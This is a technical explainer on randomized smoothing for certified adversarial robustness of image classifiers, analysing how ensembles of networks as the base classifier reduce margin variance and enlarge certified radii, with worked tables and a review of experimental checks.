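# Ensembles as base classifiers for randomized smoothing: variance reduction, certified radii and how many members to use

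## Randomized smoothing, certified radii and ensembles

Randomized smoothing gives a classifier, typically a neural network that labels images, a provable guarantee against small malicious changes to its input. The method makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common class. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the input change that provably cannot overturn it. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues first proposed the idea as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tight version of the guarantee. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, replaced the single network with an ensemble, a set of networks whose outputs are averaged, and reported larger guarantees.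 Ten networks take about ten times as much computation to run as one, so the size of the gain matters.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses so that the classifier gets the input wrong. Defences that withstood every known attack have often failed against later ones, which is the main reason for wanting a proof of robustness. Such a proof needs a measure of the size of a change, which here is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

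### From votes to a radius

The model that runs on the noisy copies is the base classifier. Write f(x) for its scores on an input x, one score per class, and F(x) for the class with the highest score. The noise ε is Gaussian and independent across input coordinates, with standard deviation σ_ε, the noise level. The smoothed classifier G returns the class that F predicts most often under that noise:

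G(x) = the class c for which P(F(x + ε) = c) is largest.

Call that class A. The probability that F predicts A on a noisy copy is the top-class probability p_A. Suppose every other class has probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that G still returns A at x + δ for every perturbation δ shorter than

R = (σ_ε / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) ≈ 1.96. In practice they set p_B to 1 − p_A, as if every vote that A loses went to a single rival, and the formula shrinks to

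R = σ_ε · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The shortcut can give a smaller certified radius than the full formula. If p_A is 0.8 and the runner-up has a probability of only 0.1, the full formula gives 1.06σ_ε and the shortcut gives 0.84σ_ε. Cohen and colleagues accept the smaller radius because, in their experiments, most of the votes that did not go to A went to a single other class.

The proof considers the worst case. We know only that F predicts A on a share p_A of the noise cloud around x, and the worst case is the F consistent with this that loses the most votes for A when the centre of the cloud moves by δ. An argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing shows that the boundary between A and its rival is then a flat plane perpendicular to δ, at distance σ_ε·Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the move, A's share of the votes is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ_ε), which stays above one half until the centre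 of the cloud reaches the plane.

So the certified radius R is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, and equals that distance in the worst case. No larger radius can be proved from p_A alone, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just past R. A trained network need not be the worst case, and its smoothed version may keep the same answer well beyond R.

### CERTIFY: estimating the radius from a finite sample

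No one can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, with an algorithm they call CERTIFY. It takes a base classifier, an input, a noise level, two sample sizes and an error rate α, and runs as follows.

1. Draw n₀ noisy copies of the input (100 in their experiments), run the base classifier on each, and take the most frequent class as the candidate for A.
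2. Draw n fresh noisy copies (100,000 in their experiments) and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound L on p_A that holds with confidence 1 − α.
4. If L is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σ_ε·Φ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch needs new samples because a class may lead in the first batch partly by luck, and reusing the same draws would then overstate its probability. If the first step picks a class that is not the most probable one, the guarantee still holds, because that class has a probability of at most one half and CERTIFY therefore abstains except with probability α.

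The bound L in the third step is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the value of p_A at which the binomial probability of a vote count at least as high as the one observed is exactly α. With the usual setting of α = 0.001, the chance that CERTIFY returns a radius within which G is not robust is at most 0.1% per input.

If 80,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of an input are classified as A, with σ_ε = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A is about 0.796. Φ⁻¹(0.796) is about 0.828, and multiplying by 0.25 gives a certified radius of about 0.207. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.8, the radius would be 0.210, so uncertainty about p_A at this sample count reduces the radius by less than 2%.

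### The ceiling that the sample count sets

Sampling uncertainty reduces the certified radius far more when the vote is nearly unanimous. If a base classifier has top-class probability p, all n copies vote for A with probability pⁿ. When that happens, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), the solution of pⁿ = α. For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, this bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of it is 3.81. Even a base classifier that predicts A for every input, and so has an infinite true radius, gets a certified radius of only 3.81σ_ε.

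The largest certifiable radius grows very slowly with the number of samples. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of 4σ_ε takes roughly 10⁵ samples, which is the right order of magnitude; their formula gives about 218,000. A radius of 5σ_ε would take about 24 million. The table applies the Clopper–Pearson bound at α = 0.001 to two inputs, one on which 80% of the copies vote for A and one on which all of them do.

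| Sample count n | Certified radius, 80% of votes | Certified radius, all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.70σ_ε | 2.46σ_ε |
| 10,000 | 0.80σ_ε | 3.20σ_ε |
| 100,000 | 0.83σ_ε | 3.81σ_ε |
| 1,000,000 | 0.84σ_ε | 4.35σ_ε |
| No limit | 0.84σ_ε | no limit |

Going from 100,000 to a million noisy copies barely increases the certified radius for the contested input, because p_A itself limits the radius. Changing the base classifier can help a great deal there. For the easy input, only the sample count limits the radius, so changing the base classifier has no effect.

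### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

Certified accuracy at r, one of two summary numbers common in the literature, is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. Papers report an approximation, because each certificate has a probability of up to α of being wrong, but Cohen and colleagues found the difference negligible when α is small. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a 110-layer residual network as the base classifier. The accuracies are percentages, and the last column adds the ceiling of 3.81σ_ε.

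| σ_ε | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3.81 |

The ceiling causes the abrupt zeros. Reading down a column shows that more noise permits larger radii but makes the images harder to classify, which lowers accuracy at small radii. Comparing base classifiers therefore means little unless they run at the same noise level. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) shows that the best noise level differs widely from one image to the next. It also proves that a certificate stays valid when σ_ε depends on the input, provided σ_ε is constant throughout the certified region. The paper's system predicts a noise level for each image, which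 adds about 60% to the computation needed for inference.

The average certified radius (ACR) summarizes a row of such a table in one number. It is the mean certified radius over the n test inputs, counting misclassified inputs and abstentions as zero. It also equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against r, because an input with radius R adds 1/n to the curve's height at every r from 0 to R.

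ACR gives a lot of weight to easy inputs. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ_ε to a radius, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.25σ_ε. On four test images, one classifier might get radii of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 and misclassify the fourth image, for an ACR of 0.275. Another might get 0.35 on three images and misclassify the fourth, for an ACR of 0.2625. The first has the higher ACR, but at r = 0.3 it certifies one image while the second certifies three. ACR is best read alongside certified accuracy at a few fixed radii.

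### What a certificate leaves out

The theorem covers only perturbations of bounded ℓ2 length, which gives some weak protection in other norms. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a perturbation that shifts every value by t has an ℓ2 length of about 55t. An ℓ2 radius of 0.25 thus guards against a uniform shift of about one brightness level in 255. Other noise distributions give direct certificates for other norms, and Horváth and colleagues list several. They also cite proofs by two other groups that for ℓp norms with p above 2, the achievable radius shrinks quickly as the number of pixels grows.

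A rotated or shifted image may lie far outside any ℓ2 ball that smoothing can certify, even though a person would hardly see a difference. The Gaussian certificate above also gives no protection against attacks on the training data. Certifying against an attacker who flips training labels requires a different noise distribution and a different certificate, which *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) derives by generalizing smoothing to arbitrary noise distributions over arbitrary spaces.

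A certificate also does not show that the prediction is correct, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Position*. It only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, so if an attacker has already altered the input, the certificate may guarantee the wrong answer. In their example, a useless classifier that gives the same class a probability of 0.75 everywhere receives a certificate on every input. They add that an attacker who sees the certificates can use them to rule out places to search, and that the guarantee does not cover backdoors or model theft. In experiments, certified accuracy avoids the problem of certifying wrong predictions because researchers know the true labels, which a deployed system lacks.

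The program that approximates G can also behave differently from G. Inside the certified radius, p_A may fall to just above one half, and a program that predicts from a modest number of noisy copies will then often abstain. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could force such abstentions.

### Four ways to train the base classifier

The theorem holds regardless of how the base classifier was trained, but p_A depends heavily on the training. Most of the networks in the ensemble experiments come from four training methods.

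Gaussian noise augmentation, which Cohen and colleagues adopted from Lécuyer and colleagues, adds noise at level σ_ε to the training images and otherwise leaves training unchanged. Without it, the network would train only on clean images and might not classify noisy ones well.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) introduced SmoothAdv in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. The method searches for the perturbation that most damages the smoothed classifier's averaged output, then trains on noisy copies of the perturbed image. The robustness guarantee comes from smoothing the trained network, not from the search, which is heuristic.

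*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) trains without searching for adversarial examples. It adds a term to the training loss that increases the certified radius of correctly classified images. A vote count gives no usable gradient, so it computes the radius from averaged class probabilities.

Jongheon Jeong and Jinwoo Shin proposed consistency training in 2020. It replaces MACER's extra term with one that penalises disagreement between the network's outputs on different noisy copies of the same image. Horváth and colleagues describe the new term as easier to optimise.

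The methods differ greatly in training time. Horváth and colleagues trained a 110-layer network for CIFAR-10 on one graphics card in 1.7 hours with Gaussian augmentation, 3.3 hours with consistency training and between 27.5 and 103 hours with SmoothAdv. The choice of method can also make a large difference to certified accuracy. With the same architecture and certification algorithm as Cohen and colleagues, Salman and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5, and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. Ensembles should be judged by what they add to gains like these. The four methods date from 2020 or earlier, and Sun and colleagues report that the best results at small radii now come from a different construction, in which a diffusion model removes the noise before an ordinary classifier processes the image.

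### An ensemble as the base classifier

An ensemble here is a set of k networks, its members, and k is the ensemble size. In the main experiments of Horváth and colleagues the members share one architecture and one training method and differ only in the random seed of training. To combine them, the researchers average the members' raw output scores, before any conversion to probabilities:

f̄(x) = (1/k) · (f¹(x) + f²(x) + … + fᵏ(x)).

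The ensemble predicts the class with the highest average score. This is soft voting, and its result can differ from a majority vote of the members. Suppose three members score two classes, A and B, and the differences between their scores for A and B are 3, −1 and −1. Two of the three members predict B, but the average difference is 1/3, so the ensemble predicts A.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to ensembles because it holds for any function from inputs to classes, and soft voting followed by picking the top class is such a function. CERTIFY also runs unchanged. For each noise draw ε, all k members receive the same noisy input x + ε, and the top class of their averaged scores counts as one vote. The n votes then enter the same Clopper–Pearson bound. The bound requires independent noise draws but not independent members, so k identical networks would still give a valid certificate,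 though no better than a single network's.

With an ensemble of k networks, CERTIFY needs k·n network evaluations for n votes. At n = 100,000, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image for a single 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, and 110 seconds for a single 50-layer network on ImageNet, a set of much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. An ensemble multiplies these times by k unless a faster certification procedure makes up for it. The extra evaluations do not increase the largest radius CERTIFY can return. Ten members and 100,000 noisy copies make a million evaluations but only 100,000 votes, so the maximum is still 3.81σ_ε.

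At a fixed noise level and sample count, the radius can therefore grow only if p_A increases. In the worked example above, a single network predicted the majority class on 80,000 of 100,000 noisy copies, which gave a radius of 0.207. If an ensemble predicted that class on 90,000 copies of the same image, the radius would be 0.316, about 50% larger. Sampling more noisy copies could not raise the single network's radius above 0.210. Whether an ensemble would predict the majority class more often depends on how averaging affects the margin (the majority class's score minus a rival's) as the noise varies.

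## Theory: why averaging members steadies the margin

Averaging the scores of several networks does not change the typical margin, but it reduces how much the margin varies between noisy copies of the input. If the typical margin is positive, it then falls below zero on fewer copies, so the ensemble assigns more of them to the majority class A. Horváth and colleagues built a small statistical model of this variation. It gives the amount that k members remove and the amount that remains however many members are used. With one more assumption, it also gives the effect on the certified radius.

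### The model for a single input

Fix an input x. Member l receives the noisy copy x + ε and produces one score per class, which the model splits into two parts:

fˡ(x + ε) = y_cˡ + y_pˡ.

The training component y_cˡ is the member's scores on the clean input (c for clean). It differs between members because each started training from a different random seed. Over all possible seeds, it has mean vector c and covariance matrix Σ_c. The noise component y_pˡ is the change in the scores caused by the input noise (p for perturbation). It has mean zero and covariance Σ_p. All members share c, Σ_c and Σ_p because they have the same architecture and training method. Horváth and colleagues assume that the two components are independent, since the first reflects the whole course of training and the second reflects the network's behaviour close to x.

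The zero mean follows if the scores are roughly linear near x, because Gaussian noise then raises a score as often as it lowers it. Where the scores curve, the noise can shift their average. Defining y_cˡ as the member's average scores over noisy copies of x avoids this, since y_pˡ then has a mean of zero by construction. The derivation works with either definition.

For one network, the margin against a rival class i has mean c_A − c_i. Its variance is the sum of a noise part V_p and a training part V_c, and both have the form

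V = σ_A² + σ_i² − 2ρ·σ_A·σ_i.

σ_A and σ_i are the standard deviations of the two classes' scores in the component concerned, and ρ is the correlation between the two scores within one network. The last term matters because noise that raises both scores equally does not change the margin, so a network's scores can vary a lot while its margin stays steady.

### How much variance k members remove

The ensemble's margin is the average of its members' margins, so its mean is still c_A − c_i. Its variance depends on how similarly the members behave. Horváth and colleagues assume that the covariance between two members' scores is one member's own covariance multiplied by a factor ζ between 0 and 1, which gives ζ_p·Σ_p for the noise component and ζ_c·Σ_c for the training component. Members are uncorrelated at ζ = 0 and perfectly correlated at ζ = 1. (The main text of the paper misprints perfect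 correlation as ζ = 0.) Because a margin is a difference of scores, the same factors apply, and the covariance between two members' margins is ζ_p·V_p + ζ_c·V_c.

The variance of an average of k quantities is the sum of all k² covariances among them, divided by k². Of these, k pair a member with itself and equal V. The other k(k − 1) pair two different members and equal ζV. For either component, the ratio of the ensemble's variance to a single network's is therefore

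(k + k(k − 1)ζ) / k² = (1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k = ζ + (1 − ζ)/k.

Horváth and colleagues give the middle form and note that it tends to ζ as k grows. Rearranging it gives the form on the right, which splits the variance into two parts. A fraction ζ is common to all members, and averaging does not reduce it. Averaging k members reduces the remaining fraction, 1 − ζ, to (1 − ζ)/k.

So ζ determines how much variance averaging can remove, but k members remove a share 1 − 1/k of that removable variance for any ζ. Two members remove half of it, three remove two thirds, five remove 80%, ten remove 90% and fifty remove 98%. The tenth member contributes about one percentage point.

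The floor on the variance ratio can be high. When ζ = 0, the ratio is 1/k, so any ensemble can be described by the number of independent members that would reduce the variance equally. At ζ = 0.4, ten members reduce the variance as much as about 2.2 independent ones would, and infinitely many reduce it only as much as 2.5 would.

A negative ζ would reduce the variance further, but many networks cannot all vary strongly in opposition to one another. Because a variance cannot be negative, ζ can be no lower than −1/(k − 1), which is about −0.11 for ten members.

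### The same factor in older work on ensembles

Horváth and colleagues say their model is closely related to one in Tumer and Ghosh's *Error Correlation and Error Reduction in Ensemble Classifiers* (1996), which concerns ordinary classifiers without added noise. Tumer and Ghosh's 1999 chapter, *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, derives the model. It treats a classifier's outputs as the true class probabilities plus errors. The errors move the decision boundary away from the best possible one, and the resulting extra error rate is proportional to the variance of the boundary's position. Averaging N classifiers whose errors have correlation δ multiplies the extra error by (1 + δ(N − 1))/N, the same factor as above. Averaging does not remove an error that all the classifiers share, which the chapter calls bias.

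The chapter also reports error correlations on a set of underwater sonar recordings. They were between 0.77 and 0.89 for two runs of the same kind of small neural network on the same features, 0.21 and 0.38 for two different kinds of network on the same features, and slightly negative for networks of the same kind on different features. Averaging helped more when the errors were less correlated. Averaging seven runs of one network type reduced its error rate from 7.47% to 7.11%. The other type had error rates of 6.79% and 10.94% on the two feature sets, and averaging seven of its networks across both sets reduced the error rate to 3.42%.

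These results are relevant to smoothing because the usual ensemble there also consists of repeated runs of one network, the arrangement with the highest correlations in the sonar data. The correlation values themselves do not apply to smoothing, because Tumer and Ghosh measured errors across a whole dataset, whereas ζ_p describes how two networks respond to noise around one image. Tumer and Ghosh also warn that training members on different subsets of the data, a common way to lower the correlation, can make each member worse and cancel the benefit.

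### From variance to radius

The certified radius depends on p_A, which the variance alone does not determine. Horváth and colleagues therefore also assume that the scores are Gaussian. They justify this for the training component by the central limit theorem, and for the noise component by the fact that Gaussian noise stays Gaussian when it passes through a linear function.

With two classes there is only one margin. Call its mean μ and its standard deviation s(k). The ensemble votes for A whenever the margin is positive, so

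p_A = Φ(μ/s(k)) and R = σ_ε·Φ⁻¹(p_A) = σ_ε·μ/s(k).

Horváth and colleagues calculate radii numerically and do not give this formula, but it follows from their assumptions. Going from one network to k members multiplies the radius by s(1)/s(k), which equals 1/√(ζ + (1 − ζ)/k) when the same ζ applies to all the variance. This factor cannot exceed 1/√ζ.

Take an input with μ = 0.5, s(1) = 1 and ζ = 0.4 at noise level σ_ε = 0.25, and suppose for now that input noise causes all the variation in the margin. These values are illustrative, not measured.

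| Members k | Margin variance | p_A | Radius | Share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 69.1% | 0.125 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 74.1% | 0.161 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 75.6% | 0.173 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 77.0% | 0.184 | 82% |
| 50 | 0.41 | 78.2% | 0.195 | 96% |
| No limit | 0.40 | 78.5% | 0.198 | 100% |

At ζ = 0.4, three members remove two thirds of the removable variance but deliver only half of the possible gain in radius. The radius depends on one over the standard deviation, so the same reduction in variance increases it more when the variance is already low. This gap is smaller when the members are more alike. At ζ = 0.8, three members deliver 63% of the possible gain, but the full gain is only 12% of the single network's radius, compared with 58% at ζ = 0.4.

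With more than two classes, p_A is the probability that A's margins over all the other classes are positive at once. Averaging still helps if all the mean margins are positive. If every margin is positive on a given noise draw, shrinking each margin's deviation from its mean by the same factor moves the margin towards a positive number, so it stays positive and the vote is still for A. In the Gaussian model, averaging has the same effect on p_A as this uniform shrinking, provided ζ is the same for all classes.

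### Inputs near the decision boundary and far from it

Horváth and colleagues write that ensembles have the strongest effect close to the decision boundary. The Gaussian model can be used to check this. The next table compares one network with an ensemble of ten, again at ζ = 0.4 and σ_ε = 0.25, for inputs at increasing distances from the boundary. The first column gives that distance as the mean margin divided by a single network's standard deviation. The certified radii are those CERTIFY would typically return for 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001.

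| μ/s(1) | p_A, k = 1 | p_A, k = 10 | True radius, k = 1 | True radius, k = 10 | Certified, k = 1 | Certified, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | abstains | abstains |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 77.0% | 0.125 | 0.184 | 0.122 | 0.181 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 93.0% | 0.250 | 0.369 | 0.246 | 0.364 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 99.8% | 0.500 | 0.737 | 0.493 | 0.719 |
| 3 | 99.87% | 99.9995% | 0.750 | 1.106 | 0.730 | 0.953 |
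| 4 | 99.997% | over 99.9999% | 1.000 | 1.474 | 0.913 | 0.953 |

On the decision boundary, where μ = 0, the ensemble doesn't change p_A, because half of a symmetric distribution lies below zero however narrow it is. For a small reduction in variance, the gain in p_A peaks at μ/s = 1, where (μ/s)·φ(μ/s) is largest, with φ the normal density. For this ensemble, the gain peaks at μ/s(1) ≈ 0.8, where p_A rises by about nine percentage points.

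The true radius, by contrast, grows by 47% in every row below the first, so the absolute gain increases with distance from the boundary. The certified radius does not reflect most of that gain, because CERTIFY's 100,000 samples cap it at 3.81σ_ε. In the last row, the certified radius grows by only 4%.

The claim holds up best as a comparison between adding members and adding samples. Horváth and colleagues go on to explain it that way, with more members helping where p_A is well below 1 and more samples helping where it is close to 1.

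When the sample count is small, an ensemble can also avoid abstentions very close to the boundary. With 1,000 noisy copies, CERTIFY abstains unless at least 550 of them agree. At μ/s(1) = 0.1, a single network typically gets about 540 votes for A and abstains, while the ensemble of ten gets about 559 and receives a certificate with a very small radius.

### When the average is wrong

The same algebra applies when A is a wrong class. Suppose the correct class has a mean margin of −0.5 against a wrong one, with the other values as in the worked case. A single network then predicts the correct class on 30.9% of noisy copies, and an ensemble of ten on 23.0%. The smoothed classifier returns the wrong class in both cases, but the ensemble increases the radius certified for that wrong answer from 0.125 to 0.184.

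Certified accuracy and ACR do not reflect this growth. Averaging can correct a mistake that a minority of members make, because the average margin may still be positive, but it reinforces a mistake that the training method produces with nearly every seed.

### How much depends on the Gaussian assumption

Horváth and colleagues also give a bound that assumes no particular distribution. Chebyshev's inequality states that at most a fraction 1/t² of any distribution lies t or more standard deviations from its mean. Apply it to each margin, with mean μ_i and standard deviation s_i(k), and add up the chances of losing to each rival:

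p_A ≥ 1 − Σ s_i(k)²/μ_i², provided every μ_i is positive.

The right-hand side rises towards 1 as the variances shrink, but in the worked case it is negative at every ensemble size, going from 1 − 4 = −3 for one network to 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 for an infinite ensemble. A probability is never negative, so the bound gives no information in this case and does not prove in general that ensembles help.

The bound is too weak to certify anything over a wide range of μ/s. Certification needs p_A above one half, and with two classes the bound reaches one half only when μ/s is at least √2, where p_A is already 92% under the Gaussian assumption. Cantelli's sharper one-sided inequality gives p_A ≥ μ²/(μ² + s²), which exceeds one half only when μ is larger than s. At μ = s, the Gaussian p_A is already 84%. The worked case does not meet this condition, so Cantelli's inequality cannot certify it either.

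p_A can fall even when its lower bound rises. Suppose a margin is +1 on 90% of noisy copies and −4 on the other 10%, giving a mean of 0.5. Averaging two members with independent margins of this kind halves the variance. But the average is negative whenever either margin is −4, so p_A falls from 90% to 81% and the radius from 1.28σ_ε to 0.88σ_ε. With enough such members p_A would approach 1, but a few do worse than a single member.

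For inputs near the boundary, the argument depends on the shape of the margin's distribution as well as its variance. A network that is usually right by a little but occasionally wrong by a lot could do worse in a small ensemble than alone. Horváth and colleagues report that Gaussian distributions fit the scores of their trained networks well, so such cases are probably uncommon.

### A trained ensemble is fixed

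A second difficulty is that the p_A in Horváth and colleagues' formula is an average over all the ensembles one might have trained, because the formula's variance includes components from both the members' seeds and the input noise. A certificate concerns one particular ensemble, whose seeds are fixed by the time CERTIFY runs, so only the input noise varies.

The model is easy to restate for that ensemble. Let m be its mean margin over noisy copies, which is just the average of its members' mean margins, and let s_p(k) be the standard deviation due to noise alone. With two classes and Gaussian noise effects, the radius for the correct class is

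R = σ_ε·m/s_p(k) if m is positive, and zero otherwise.

Reducing the noise component makes s_p(k) smaller, which enlarges the radius of any ensemble with a positive m. Reducing the training component instead keeps m closer to its mean μ over repeated trainings.

Less variation between seeds means fewer wrong answers when μ is positive, but it does not increase the average radius. The radius, max(0, R), is a convex function of R because it stays at zero when R is negative and equals R when R is positive. By Jensen's inequality, less variation therefore lowers the mean radius or leaves it unchanged.

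The table illustrates this with μ = 0.5 and σ_ε = 0.25, as before. It splits the total variance of 1 equally between the two components and sets both ζ_p and ζ_c to 0.4. Each row reduces one component, both or neither to its level in an ensemble of ten.

| Component reduced | Chance over seeds that the answer is right | Mean radius, wrong answers counted as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (one network) | 76% | 0.212 |
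| Training only | 85% | 0.190 |
| Noise only | 76% | 0.313 |
| Both (ten members) | 85% | 0.280 |

In the two-class model, the whole gain in mean radius comes from the noise component, and the training component offsets part of it. The mean radius grows by 32% overall, compared with 47% when noise accounted for all the variance. To predict ACR, an experimenter should therefore measure ζ_p, although ζ_c matters more for accuracy.

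With many classes, averaging can also have the opposite effect. The closest rival largely determines the radius, and members trained from different seeds may have different closest rivals. Suppose one member's mean margins against two rivals are 0.2 and 0.8, and another's are 0.8 and 0.2. Each member's smallest margin is 0.2, but their average has a margin of 0.5 against both rivals. Averaging out the training component can therefore enlarge the radius, but the model does not show which effect is stronger.

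### The geometry: averaging gradients

The noise component has a simple geometric meaning if the scores are linear around x. This reading is not in Horváth and colleagues' paper, though it uses the same linearity assumption. Write the margin of member l as

mₗ + gₗ·ε,

where gₗ is the gradient of its margin, the direction in which the margin rises fastest, with a length equal to the steepness. Under Gaussian noise the margin has variance σ_ε²·‖gₗ‖², and the margins of members l and j have covariance σ_ε²·gₗ·gⱼ. If all the gradients have the same length, the correlation between two members is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. ζ_p is then that cosine, averaged over pairs of members.

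The ensemble's margin has the averaged gradient ḡ. Since s_p(k) = σ_ε·‖ḡ‖, the noise level cancels and the radius becomes

R = m/‖ḡ‖.

This is the distance from x to the plane where the ensemble's margin is zero. Averaging moves this boundary away from x because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes the averaged gradient shorter than the individual ones. In the worked case each gradient has length 4, because 0.25 × 4 = 1, and a single network's boundary is 0.5/4 = 0.125 away. If two members' gradients are about 66 degrees apart (cosine 0.4), their average has length 3.35 and the boundary is 0.149 away. The part of the gradient that all members share does not cancel, and it sets the floor ζ_p.

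An attacker's most effective direction against one member is less effective against the others, so the attacker needs a larger perturbation to reduce the average margin to zero.

Linearity is a strong assumption here because the scores would have to be nearly linear over the length of a typical noise vector. On CIFAR-10 at σ_ε = 0.25, that length is about 14, far longer than any radius in the tables above. The equal-length assumption can also fail. If one member's margin is much steeper than the others', its gradient dominates the average, and adding that member can shorten the radius.

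### Steepness, variance and margin

Without linearity, the gradient picture survives as an inequality. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality states that for a smooth function h of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_ε in each coordinate,

Var[h] ≤ σ_ε²·E[‖∇h‖²].

The variance is at most σ_ε² times the mean squared steepness, and the two are equal when h is linear. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) brought this inequality to randomized smoothing in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*. They applied it to single networks, but it also holds for the margin of an ensemble. If the members' gradients disagree, the variance of their average has a low upper bound, even when the gradients vary from point to point. If the margin is Gaussian, the radius is at least m divided by the root mean square length of the averaged gradient.

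A related certificate needs no noise. The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest ratio between a change in its scores and the change in the input that causes it. Yusuke Tsuzuku and colleagues proved in 2018 that no perturbation shorter than margin/(√2·L) can change the prediction. The √2 appears because a margin is the difference of two scores. Like m/‖ḡ‖, this radius is a margin divided by a steepness. Smoothing depends on the typical steepness around x, whereas this radius uses the worst steepness anywhere, which for ordinary deep networks is hard to compute and often makes the radius much too small.

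Smoothing and the base classifier's Lipschitz constant both limit how steep the smoothed classifier can be. Delattre and colleagues proved a joint limit that is up to 21% lower than either gives alone, which makes the certified radius up to about 26% larger. On CIFAR-10, with a small network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 5, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 27.2% using the Lipschitz constant alone, 28.2% using smoothing alone and 39.1% using the joint limit.

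The "variance" in Delattre and colleagues' title concerns the sampling error in the estimate of the smoothed classifier's output, not the variance of the margin. In CERTIFY each noisy copy casts a whole vote, which can create variance that the network's outputs do not have. If an output between 0 and 1 stays very close to one half and falls equally often on either side, its own variance is tiny, but the votes split evenly and have the largest variance possible, 1/4. Delattre and colleagues therefore let each noisy copy contribute graded class scores and bound the sampling error with Bernstein's inequality, which gives a tighter bound when the observed variance is small. Their procedure picks the most favourable grading rule on a small pilot sample and certifies on fresh noise.

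They applied the procedure to an existing single classifier, a vision transformer whose input images are first denoised by a diffusion model. With the best of three noise levels chosen at each radius, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 58.3% to 60.2% at radius 0.5 and from 29.9% to 32.4% at radius 1.0, with almost no extra computation. On ImageNet, it rose from 51.6% to 53.9% at radius 1.0 and did not change at radius 1.5.

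In the model, averaging members raises p_A itself, so Delattre and colleagues understate its effect when they cite Horváth and colleagues' ensembles as another way to reduce sampling variance. A better estimate of an unchanged p_A would add very little to the radius of an input near the boundary.

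## Measurements on trained networks: does the variance model fit?

In an appendix, Horváth and colleagues checked the assumptions of their variance model on 50 copies of ResNet20, a small 20-layer residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian augmentation and different random seeds. They ran all 50 networks on 100 images with 1,000 noise draws per image. They judged the agreement with the model excellent at σ_ε = 0.25 and good at σ_ε = 1.0. Some of that agreement follows from the definitions and would have appeared with any networks.

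### The average effect of noise

The model assumes that the changes noise makes to a member's scores average to zero. To test this, Horváth and colleagues took the score on the clean image as the training component and averaged each network's change in score over the noisy copies. At σ_ε = 0.25 the averages were very close to zero. At σ_ε = 1.0 they spread out much more, which Horváth and colleagues attribute to the scores no longer being roughly linear over such distances. A typical noise vector at that level has a length of about 55, four times as long as at 0.25. Training only on very noisy images may add to the problem, since the network then gets no clean examples.

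When the training component is defined as the average score over noisy copies, only the shape of the distribution is left to test. Under this definition, the standardized noise effects closely followed a Gaussian curve at both noise levels, 0.25 and 1.0. Under the clean-image definition, they followed it closely at 0.25 but differed noticeably at 1.0.

An average change of zero does not show that the scores are linear, because a score that flattens out equally in both directions also has an average change of zero. The averaged-gradient picture therefore remains a simplification even at low noise.

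The Gaussian fit is also weak evidence about the tails, which determine large radii. A radius of 3σ_ε requires a negative margin on at most about one noisy copy in 740, and 1,000 draws per image are too few to measure a rate that low. The fit is more informative near the decision boundary, where p_A depends on the middle of the distribution.

### Independence of the two components

Horváth and colleagues tested whether the training and noise components are independent by computing their covariance at σ_ε = 0.25. When they defined the training component as an average over noisy copies, the covariance was zero by construction, because for each network the training component is constant and the noise effect averages to zero. Defining the training component on the clean image doesn't force the covariance to be zero, and with that definition they found only very small covariances.

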